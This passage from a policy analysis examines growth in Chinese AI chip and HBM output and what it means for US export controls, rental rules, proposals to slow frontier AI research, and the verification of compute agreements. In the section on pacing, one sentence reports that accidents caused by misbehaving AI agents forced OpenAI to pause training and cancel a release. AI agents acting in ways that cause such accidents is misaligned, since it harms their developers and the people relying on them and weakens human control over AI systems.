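- **More Nvidia chips in China.** If Beijing admitted the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, they would meet some of the demand that now goes to Ascends.
- **A surplus of prompt-processing chips.** The 950PR needs no HBM, so Huawei could make more of them than Chinese customers can pair with chips for generating answers.
- **A political decision.** Beijing could direct a few tens of thousands of chips to a friendly government, whatever the shortage at home. That would be a small loss to China and a large national system for many countries.
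- **Better memory supply.** By 2030, the middle forecast gives China 7.5 million H100e a year, and exporting a tenth of that would mean 750,000.

The third is the most likely before 2028. A general surplus looks unlikely, and even Bernstein's reported forecast, which is optimistic, has Chinese supply exceeding domestic demand by only 4% in 2028. That surplus would be worth about $3.5 billion, enough to buy roughly 90,000 H100e at current Ascend prices. The rest of the world would add more than 1,000 times that much compute in 2028 if its output doubled every year.

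### Other suppliers outside the United States

South Korea, Japan and several European countries have companies that design AI chips, and some have factories or plan to build them. US controls can reach all of them.

| Company | Where its advanced logic is made | Ties to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| FuriosaAI (South Korea) | TSMC, in Taiwan | TSMC's American equipment |
| Rebellions (South Korea) | Samsung, in South Korea | Samsung's American equipment |
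| SiPearl (France) | TSMC, in Taiwan | TSMC's American equipment |
| Rapidus (Japan) | Its own factory, with volume production planned for 2027 | Process technology from IBM and American equipment |

South Korea comes closest to a complete supply chain. Samsung can make logic dies and HBM and package them together, so a Korean designer can avoid TSMC. But Samsung's factories use etching, deposition and inspection machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, which gives the US government jurisdiction over their output under the foreign direct product rule. ASML's EUV machines also depend on the US, because an ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes their light sources. Defying the US would also put South Korea's largest export industry at risk.

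Chip designers outside the United States and China also sell in small volumes. Epoch AI's sales database covered five American and Chinese designers for most of its history, before adding Cambricon, and those five account for the large majority of world compute. European designers have a small home market, since the European Union hosts less than 5% of high-performance AI compute and the United States about 75%, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. China is therefore the only sizeable source of AI chips that can keep producing without US consent, although its production still depends on imported machines, parts and materials.

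Chinese chips could matter a great deal if TSMC stopped production, for instance because of a war over Taiwan. If the stoppage removed 90% of the 128 million H100e expected outside China in 2028, China's 1.6 million would be 11% of the world's new compute instead of about 1%. Chinese industry would also suffer. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

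### Effects on memory and chip markets

Chinese factories may affect world supply more through memory than through AI chips. Epoch AI finds that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 52% of component spending on AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. Memory is so scarce that Nvidia is cutting the planned memory capacity of its next flagship chip.

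CXMT's ordinary DRAM eases this shortage indirectly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron divide their wafers between HBM and ordinary DRAM. When CXMT sells more memory for phones and computers, the other three can move wafers to HBM without leaving the makers of those devices short, and most of that HBM goes into American-designed AI chips.

Beijing's push for Chinese HBM is an inefficient use of the world's memory wafers, because yields at SK Hynix are nearly three times as high as at CXMT. The world would get more HBM if CXMT kept to ordinary memory and SK Hynix converted the same number of wafers. China accepts the waste because it cannot legally buy the HBM that SK Hynix would make. The loss to everyone else is modest for now, because CXMT was expected to use less than a tenth of its wafers for HBM at the end of 2026, but the loss would grow with that share.

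Chinese demand moving away from Nvidia has a larger effect on other buyers. Epoch AI found that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's leading source of AI compute, measured by rated performance, in the year to early 2026. Nvidia's chips designed for China had brought in around 15% of its sales while they were legal. One of them, the H20, uses the same large die as the H100 and a similar amount of memory, but counts as only 0.15 of an H100 in computing power. Each H20 Nvidia did not have to make therefore freed parts for a chip up to seven times as powerful. The real gain was smaller, because some H20s probably used dies with too many faults for a full H100.

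Finished chips are harder to redirect. In the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia sold no H20s in China and about $650 million worth elsewhere, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. At roughly $11,400 each, Epoch AI's average price for that year, this was about 57,000 chips, or fewer than 9,000 H100e. But if Beijing kept out the H200s in Hong Kong and Nvidia resold them all, they would add about 600,000 H100e to the supply elsewhere, nearly 2% of the world's new compute in 2026.

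Renewed Chinese purchases would use capacity at the same factories that supply other buyers. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains that US licences for the H200 require exporters to show that sales to China will not reduce the capacity available to American customers. TSMC and the memory makers currently have no spare capacity, which makes this condition harder to meet.

Older Nvidia chips may be the strongest competition for Ascends abroad. Nvidia's newer systems deliver 1.8 to 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, which lowers the price owners can charge for older chips. If owners resold 5% of the compute sold by the end of 2025, buyers would have access to another 1 million H100e, more than the middle forecast for China's entire 2027 output. Those chips would run existing CUDA software but have fewer years of service left.

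## Judging what the growth does to US controls

US export controls limit China's computing power by restricting finished AI chips, the equipment and memory used to make Chinese chips, the work that foreign factories do for Chinese designers, and remote access to chips in other countries. A control binds if Chinese companies would have more computing power without it. Growing Chinese output could eventually stop all of these controls from binding, but at very different times.

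### The rules in force in December 2026

The main rule for finished chips is the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in January 2026. BIS reviews exports to China case by case if a chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6.5 TB/s. For anything stronger, its default is to refuse a licence. TPP is the chip's peak rate in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 (1,979 × 8) and the B300 about 54,000 (13,500 × 4), so the H200 qualifies for case-by-case review and the B300 does not.

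Nvidia must also show that its Chinese sales will not delay orders from US customers, and a laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export. Direct shipments to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial, as the law firm Covington explains in *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States first, where the government collects its 25% duty.

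For the H200, Beijing's limits now matter more than Washington's. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Chinese companies had to keep most of their US-licensed allowance, up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland. Morrison Foerster notes that US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China. The 600,000 H200s reportedly stored there have therefore apparently cleared US controls, and need only Beijing's approval to reach mainland data centres.

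The official texts suggest that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) clarified in May 2026 that existing controls covered Chinese-owned companies abroad, although some press accounts described the action as an extension of the controls. The January rule already kept a presumption of denial for any buyer with a Chinese headquarters or parent company, wherever the buyer was. The November rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also treats the requirement as an existing one.

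The November rule changed the law on renting computing power. BIS had held in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that will give Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H100s, or three of Nvidia's 72-chip B300 racks. Tencent's deal for 15,000 B200s in Japan is roughly 50 times the threshold.

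Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the chips across several sites that work as one, because BIS adds linked data centres together. But the rule has two soft spots:

- BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what an online shop or social network shows its users. ByteDance runs such systems and also trains language models, and an outsider would struggle to tell which of the two a rented chip is doing.
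- BIS will review applications to serve Chinese customers remotely case by case, while it presumes denial for most shipments to Chinese-owned companies abroad. A Chinese company therefore still has a better chance of renting a Blackwell chip than of owning one.

BIS's May 2025 warning about Huawei's Ascend chips is guidance on existing law and creates no new licence requirement. The US would find it hard to act on the warning if a friendly government, such as one in the Gulf, installed tens of thousands of Ascends.

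Congress is considering three further measures:

- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. BIS already refuses such sales by default, so the main effect would be to stop the president from allowing them, as happened with the H200.
- The MATCH Act would ban sales of immersion lithography machines to China's leading chipmakers, and servicing of the machines they have.
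- The Chip Security Act, as its sponsors introduced it in 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips, which would make smuggling harder.

Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). On 8 December, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes new limits on China's access to AI chips, and the House could vote within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Chinese production had little to do with the sudden progress. Lawmakers had worked on the bills for months, and *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) attributes the final push to doubts about whether Nvidia's leadership had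 complied with export law.

### How Chinese output changes each control

The dates below are rough judgements based on the forecasts in earlier sections. A control "stops binding" when lifting it would no longer add much to China's computing power.

| Control | Effect of more Chinese output | When it stops binding |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | Replaces part of what China cannot buy | After 2030 |
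| High-bandwidth memory | Slowly removes the tightest limit on Huawei | Around 2028 for chip numbers, later for memory speed |
| Chipmaking equipment | Increases the number of imported machines in use | Mid-2030s for DUV, late 2030s for EUV |
| Foreign factories' work | Replaces lost wafers, but not TSMC's density | After 2030 |
| Remote access | Makes rented chips a smaller share of China's total | Probably after 2030 |

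**Finished chips.** Huawei's chips may soon exceed the performance limits for the H200. The Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027, should reach about 16,000 TPP and have 9.6 TB/s of bandwidth, which is well above the bandwidth limit. The 960PR should reach about 32,000 TPP later that year. If Huawei keeps to its schedule and BIS keeps its limits, the US government will be blocking sales to China of some chips that are weaker than the best Chinese ones.

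The control would still restrict quantity. Chinese companies owned about 15% of the world's AI compute at the start of 2024. To get the same share of the compute added worldwide in 2028, they would need about 19 million H100e. The middle forecast for Chinese output that year is 1.6 million, and the high forecast is 2.9 million. In 2030 they would need 78 million, and the high forecast is 20 million. The control could stop restricting quantity sooner if Beijing refused foreign chips, as it has largely done with the H200.

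The control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is probably the most effective one today. Even with poor logic yields, Huawei could get enough processors for about 1 million HBM-equipped chips in 2026, but Chinese memory supports only about 240,000. Lifting the control would therefore raise Huawei's output quickly, without any new logic factories. By 2028, CXMT could make enough HBM that logic production becomes the tighter limit, although foreign HBM would still be faster and cheaper.

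**Equipment.** Growth in Chinese chip output initially strengthens US controls on chipmaking equipment. SMIC could have three to four times as much advanced capacity in 2030 as in 2026. Nearly all of it would depend on imported machines, so a ban on servicing them would put that production at risk. The United States cannot impose an effective ban alone, because ASML is Dutch and many of the parts and chemicals are Japanese. This leverage will start to shrink when Chinese scanners can print the finest layers, which AI Futures Project does not expect at large scale before 2033.

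The control on China's use of foreign foundries matters even while memory is scarce. Extra processors from TSMC would have no HBM to go with them, but better processors would get more computing power out of the same memory. If access to TSMC only doubled the performance of each Chinese chip with HBM, it would add about 800,000 H100e to the middle forecast for 2028. SMIC is unlikely to match TSMC's density this decade, so more SMIC wafers will not make this control redundant.

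**Remote access.** Chinese users had about 1.7 million H100e abroad at the end of 2026, up from 1 million a year earlier. At that growth rate they would have about 5 million by the end of 2028. If the November remote access rule froze the total, they would have more than 3 million fewer by then. In the middle forecast, Chinese factories add only 2.3 million over the same two years. The rule could matter more to China's position in 2028 than anything SMIC or CXMT does, provided BIS enforces it and grants few licences.

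### The argument that controls defeat themselves

Critics of export controls argue that the United States is creating the competitor it fears. Their argument has four premises:

1. Without controls, Chinese companies would have continued to depend on foreign chips and machines.
2. Controls moved Chinese customers and money towards domestic suppliers.
3. Those suppliers improved faster as a result.
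4. China gains more from this improvement than it loses from the controls.

CSIS gives the most detailed reply in its study of chipmaking equipment, which disputes the idea that China would have been content to keep buying from abroad without US controls. A 2006 government plan already called for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology. In 2015, three years before the first modern chip controls, the roadmap for Made in China 2025 set a target for each kind of equipment, including a 50% domestic share for 90–32 nm tools by 2020 and 30% for 20–14 nm tools by 2025. China's national chip fund also invested in the toolmaker AMEC in 2015.

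However, official targets are weak evidence of what companies would have bought. Chinese factories avoided domestic tools for years while foreign ones were available, whatever the plan required. CSIS accepts that controls changed this behavior. After the United States cut off sales of American chips to the telecommunications company ZTE in April 2018, China's central government told local governments to do everything in their power to promote the chip sector. In 2019, the memory maker YMTC and its suppliers assigned more than 800 people full-time to remove American products from YMTC's supply chain.

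No significant US controls applied to YMTC at the time, so it was acting out of fear of future ones. This complicates critics' case for repealing the controls, because Chinese companies would still expect Washington to reimpose them and would probably keep most of their domestic suppliers as insurance. Much of the harm to the United States from frightening Chinese buyers has already happened, and selling to them again cannot undo it.

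The evidence on whether Chinese suppliers improved faster under the controls is mixed. CSIS points out that China made its greatest progress in fields with no US controls, such as solar cells and electric cars. Tesla trained local suppliers for its Shanghai factory, and they now also serve its Chinese rivals. Foreign toolmakers gave Chinese chip factories similar help, including planning, troubleshooting and sometimes contract research on advanced processes, until US controls ended it in October 2022. Research spending at eight large Chinese toolmakers grew very quickly both before and after the controls, though growth slowed somewhat after 2021.

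Comparing chip equipment with solar cells gives only limited evidence that US controls slowed China's progress. The United States controls the hardest technologies, and China's progress in those would be slow with or without controls. CSIS itself attributes the difference between solar and chip equipment mainly to complexity. A fair test would compare controlled and uncontrolled technologies of similar difficulty, and nobody has published one.

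CSIS's data also end in 2024. Since then, Beijing's purchasing quota has helped Chinese toolmakers gain market share, which would have been unlikely to happen as quickly if American and Dutch suppliers had still seemed dependable. The premise that controls sped up Chinese toolmaking is therefore probably true for etching and deposition. There is little sign that they did so for EUV lithography, where money and determination are not the main obstacles.

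The critics' argument is wrong that China comes out ahead, at least in computing power. If Chinese companies had bought 15% of the world's new compute in 2026, they would have added about 5 million H100e, while Chinese designers will produce about 1.1 million. Even if every Chinese AI chip existed only because of US controls, an assumption very generous to the critics, the chips would replace less than a quarter of what Chinese companies might otherwise have bought. In the middle forecast for 2030, they would replace about a tenth.

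Critics of the controls have a better case if they measure China's independence from US suppliers. A China with 78 million H100e from Nvidia would be much more powerful than one with 7.5 million from Huawei, but Washington could threaten to cut off Nvidia's chips and has little control over Huawei's. The choice between the two depends on whether the United States expects to need that threat and whether it would ever carry it out against such a large customer.

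Chinese officials have a stake in persuading Washington that controls are pointless. Beijing denounced the three bills in Congress as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). But Chinese negotiators asked for relief on HBM in 2025, which they would be unlikely to do if the HBM control were helping China. Toolmakers outside China have a stake too. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA increased their sales in China faster than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, so the controls had not yet cost them much revenue. CSIS thinks stockpiling explains a good deal of that growth, however.

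### Whether selling Nvidia chips slows Huawei

A related claim is that the United States should sell China good but not leading chips, so that Huawei loses customers. This claim also depends on four premises.

| Premise | How well it holds up in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chinese companies would buy Nvidia chips in large numbers | They want to, but Beijing restricts the imports |
| Each Nvidia chip sold would replace an Ascend | Mostly false while Huawei cannot meet demand |
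| Huawei would then improve more slowly | Plausible for software, doubtful for manufacturing |
| The delay would be worth more than the computing power sold | Unlikely before Huawei's memory shortage ends |

The strongest argument for selling H200s to China concerns software. Huawei's CANN improves when demanding customers find its faults, but developers who can get H200s will keep writing for Nvidia's CUDA. If DeepSeek's engineers never have to make Ascend chips work, for example, they won't help Huawei find those faults. But Beijing can protect Huawei from this by limiting imports, and it is doing so.

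Nvidia's sales to China have little effect on Huawei's production as long as the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits it. Huawei raised prices in 2026 and still could not meet demand. If some customers bought H200s instead, others would buy the Huawei chips. Huawei would lose some pricing power, and therefore some profit, but the Chinese government can replace lost profit far more easily than missing HBM.

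The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong equal 600,000 H100e, more than a third of the middle forecast for all Chinese output in 2028. Their sale would leave China with less computing power overall only if it reduced later Chinese production by more than that. A reduction that large is more likely near the end of the decade, when Huawei may have enough memory to make more chips than it can sell. Selling Nvidia chips to China could therefore start to reduce the country's total computing power just as Huawei's chips become good enough for Beijing to do without Nvidia's.

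Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 but was back in the post by early December, is the best-known advocate of selling chips to China. In April 2026, he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia has revenue at stake in China, and its long-term position depends on developers staying with CUDA. When the H200 rule came out, Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department similarly predicted that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The government also earns money from the sales. A 25% duty on the $2.4 billion of chips Nvidia sold in the quarter to October would come to about $600 million.

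On the other side, the AI developer Anthropic argues in *2028* (2026) that the United States should tighten controls, and that there is little evidence China's own chips will challenge American leadership. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers, so it benefits commercially if they are short of chips. It also accuses them of copying American models by training on their outputs. The paper's main numerical evidence comes from the Council on Foreign Relations' forecast of Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's.

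Anthropic also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's push for self-sufficiency. This is useful evidence that the chip control constrains Chinese companies, but weaker evidence about self-sufficiency, because a Chinese executive who wants Nvidia chips has a strong incentive to assure Beijing that buying them is harmless.

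### A test for 2028

Supporters and critics of the controls can both fit almost any news to their view. When Huawei releases a new chip, critics can say the controls have failed, while supporters can say Huawei is struggling to keep up. It therefore helps to choose the measures in advance. The table sets thresholds for the end of 2028, and results between them would be inconclusive.

| Measure | If controls are working | If controls are failing |
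|---|---|---|
| Chinese output in 2028, with Chinese processors and memory | Below 1.6 million H100e | Above 2.9 million H100e |
| Compute available to US users, relative to Chinese users | More than 15 to 1 | 8 to 1 or less |
| CXMT's HBM | Yield below 50%, with foreign HBM still fetching a premium | Yield above 60%, with enough supply to end the shortage |
| Machines printing the finest layers at SMIC | Almost all from ASML | Chinese scanners in regular production |
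| Compute smuggled each year | Below the 480,000 H100e of 2025 | Several times the 2025 figure |
| Compute rented abroad | Close to the 1.7 million H100e of 2026 | 5 million H100e or more |
| Huawei's exports | Small, politically chosen deals | Large commercial sales |

The threshold of 15 to 1 needs some explanation. US users had about 40 million H100e at the end of 2026 and Chinese users about 4.9 million. If output outside China doubles each year and US users get three quarters of it, they will have about 184 million by the end of 2028. Chinese users would have 7.2 million from existing stock and the middle forecast alone, for a ratio of about 26 to 1. A ratio of 15 to 1 leaves room for another 5 million H100e from imports, smuggling and rental. (These totals ignore chips that wear out.)

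A high ratio alone would not prove that controls caused it, because American companies might have more money to spend. If controls are responsible, Chinese buyers should still be paying extra for smuggled chips and complaining of shortages. If Chinese companies could legally buy Nvidia chips but chose not to, the controls would no longer be constraining them, however large the gap.

The two columns also combine failures that need different remedies. Smuggling and rental are failures of enforcement. High Chinese output would mean that the equipment and memory controls had failed, which stricter chip controls could not fix. Anthropic's own pessimistic scenario for 2028 describes a failure of enforcement, in which Chinese developers catch up by using American computing power and Huawei plays no decisive part.

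The gap between American and Chinese AI models is a poor test of chip controls, though it attracts the most attention. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated the US lead at several months or more, and it thinks tighter controls and measures against copying could extend the lead to 12–24 months by 2028. But even if Chinese developers remain short of chips, they could stay close by copying US models' outputs, stealing the models or finding better methods. The shortage would then mainly limit how many users they could serve and how many experiments they could run.

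None of these measures can show whether the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking, because that depends on what would have happened without the controls. The closest substitute is a comparison of similar technologies. For example, US controls do not cover most hybrid bonding machines, but they do cover some of the etching and deposition machines used for tall memory stacks. If Chinese firms replaced the controlled machines sooner than uncontrolled ones of similar difficulty, that would support the critics' claim that controls sped up Chinese chipmaking.

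### Slowing AI while keeping a lead in compute

Several proposals for slowing AI development assume the United States has room to do so because China is short of chips. Parrack (2026) makes this case in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper for the research group Forethought. "Pacing" here means running frontier AI research below its maximum speed, for instance by capping the compute companies use for it, while continuing to deploy AI.

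Parrack argues that the US lead in research is only a few months and could vanish overnight if China stole or copied American models. The lead in compute is about 9 to 1, between the Institute for Progress's two estimates of 8.1 to 1 and 11 to 1, and is much harder to steal. Parrack also suggests that pacing may slow progress only a little, because accidents caused by misbehaving AI agents have already forced OpenAI to pause training and cancel a release.

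A leading US lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. This implies that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. The US lab could match the Chinese lab's speed with about 29% of its compute (1 ÷ 3.5) and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers.

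Parrack makes a similar calculation for whole countries. Let $R$ be the US advantage in compute and $s$ the share of its compute that China puts into research. If one American lab matches China's research spending, the ratio of compute left for other uses is

$$\frac{R - s}{1 - s}$$

With $R = 9$ and $s = 0.5$, the ratio is 17, which is Parrack's figure. That figure applies if only one American lab has to match China. If three labs each had to do so separately, the ratio would be 15, which hardly weakens the argument.

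Parrack considers three objections: that China could pool its compute while American companies cannot, that export controls could fail during the slowdown, and that the United States could lose its lead by accident. Pooling looks manageable for now, because Google alone owned more AI compute at the end of 2025 than all Chinese users had together, even counting smuggled and rented chips.

Parrack's formula also shows how far the controls could fail before the plan stopped working. If the US advantage halved to 4.5, the United States could match China's research and still have eight times as much compute as China for other uses. If the advantage fell to 2, it would have three times as much. The loss would affect a leading lab sooner. If the lab's advantage halved from 3.5 to 1.75, its research would be only about 1.3 times as fast as a Chinese lab's, which would leave little room to slow down.

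Chinese factories are very unlikely to halve the national advantage by 2028. Chinese users would need about 41 million H100e to bring the ratio down to 4.5 against 184 million, or 34 million more than they would have from existing stock and the middle forecast. That is more than the world's output in 2026. Only large legal sales or rentals of American-designed chips could supply that many. For a plan like Parrack's, the danger before 2030 comes mainly from Washington's licensing and enforcement.

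That conclusion depends on the United States continuing to build data centres while it slows research. A government might instead limit AI by limiting chips, which would be easier to verify than limiting research. Suppose the United States and its allies stopped adding AI compute at the end of 2026, leaving US users with 40 million H100e, while China kept building.

| Chinese production, 2027–2030 | Chinese users' compute at the end of 2030 | US advantage |
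|---|---|---|
| Middle forecast | 18 million H100e | 2.2 to 1 |
| High forecast | 37 million H100e | 1.1 to 1 |

The 2029 figures behind this table are interpolated between the forecasts for 2028 and 2030. The true ratios might be higher, because China would find it harder to expand if its foreign suppliers were keeping to a freeze. The table still shows why the kind of slowdown matters. If the United States acted alone, it could slow its research for several years and keep a large reserve of compute, but if it stopped adding chips, China's second supply chain could erase most of the US advantage by 2030.

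### Why a monitoring agreement needs China

An agreement to limit AI compute needs a way to count chips. A few governments could arrange this among themselves for most of the world's supply, because few companies make the essential parts.

| Stage | Suppliers outside China | Suppliers in China |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic dies | Mainly TSMC and Samsung | SMIC, later perhaps HLMC and Huawei-linked factories |
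| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | CXMT and XMC |
| Advanced lithography | ASML | Imported ASML machines, later perhaps Aishengna |
| Governments that could admit inspectors | Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States | China |

Inspectors at the factories outside China would have covered about 97% of the world's new AI compute in 2026, and would probably cover 96–99% in 2030. An agreement that limits the largest AI systems would set an absolute limit, so the remainder matters a great deal, though it would hardly matter in a market. The middle forecast for Chinese output in 2028 is 1.6 million H100e, which is about 1% of world supply but more than the roughly 1.2 million H100e in Colossus 2, one of the largest data centres of 2026. A country with that many uncounted chips could break almost any limit set near today's frontier.

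Outsiders cannot count Chinese chips accurately enough without China's help. Public estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differed by a factor of four. The low and high forecasts for 2028 differ by 2.1 million H100e, enough to fill about 26 campuses like Horinger. Later estimates will be better than forecasts, but they depend on sales figures, teardowns and company accounts, and a secret state programme would leave little of this evidence. Satellites can find a large data centre and measure its cooling, but they cannot show whether a factory is making phone chips or AI chips.

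Foreign suppliers give the United States and its allies a partial substitute for inspection. Chinese factories still buy nearly all of their light-sensitive chemicals for immersion lithography abroad, along with many spare parts. A supplier that knows how much of a chemical SMIC buys can estimate how many wafers it could process, even if Beijing refuses to declare anything. This check will weaken as Chinese companies replace those suppliers. Progress in Chinese materials and machines would therefore make an agreement harder to verify, even if chip output did not grow.

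China would have good reason to refuse inspectors while the current controls last. To confirm how many AI chips SMIC makes, an inspector would want to know about its machines, yields and customers, and BIS would need the same information to choose its next restrictions. An agreement would probably have to keep the data from the officials who run export controls, or offer some relief from the controls in exchange for inspection. China would also presumably demand the same access to TSMC, SK Hynix and American data centres.

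The controls give Washington something to offer in such a negotiation. HBM, servicing for ASML machines and access to TSMC are worth a lot to China today. HBM may lose much of its bargaining value around 2028 if CXMT's yields improve, and lithography could do the same in the 2030s.
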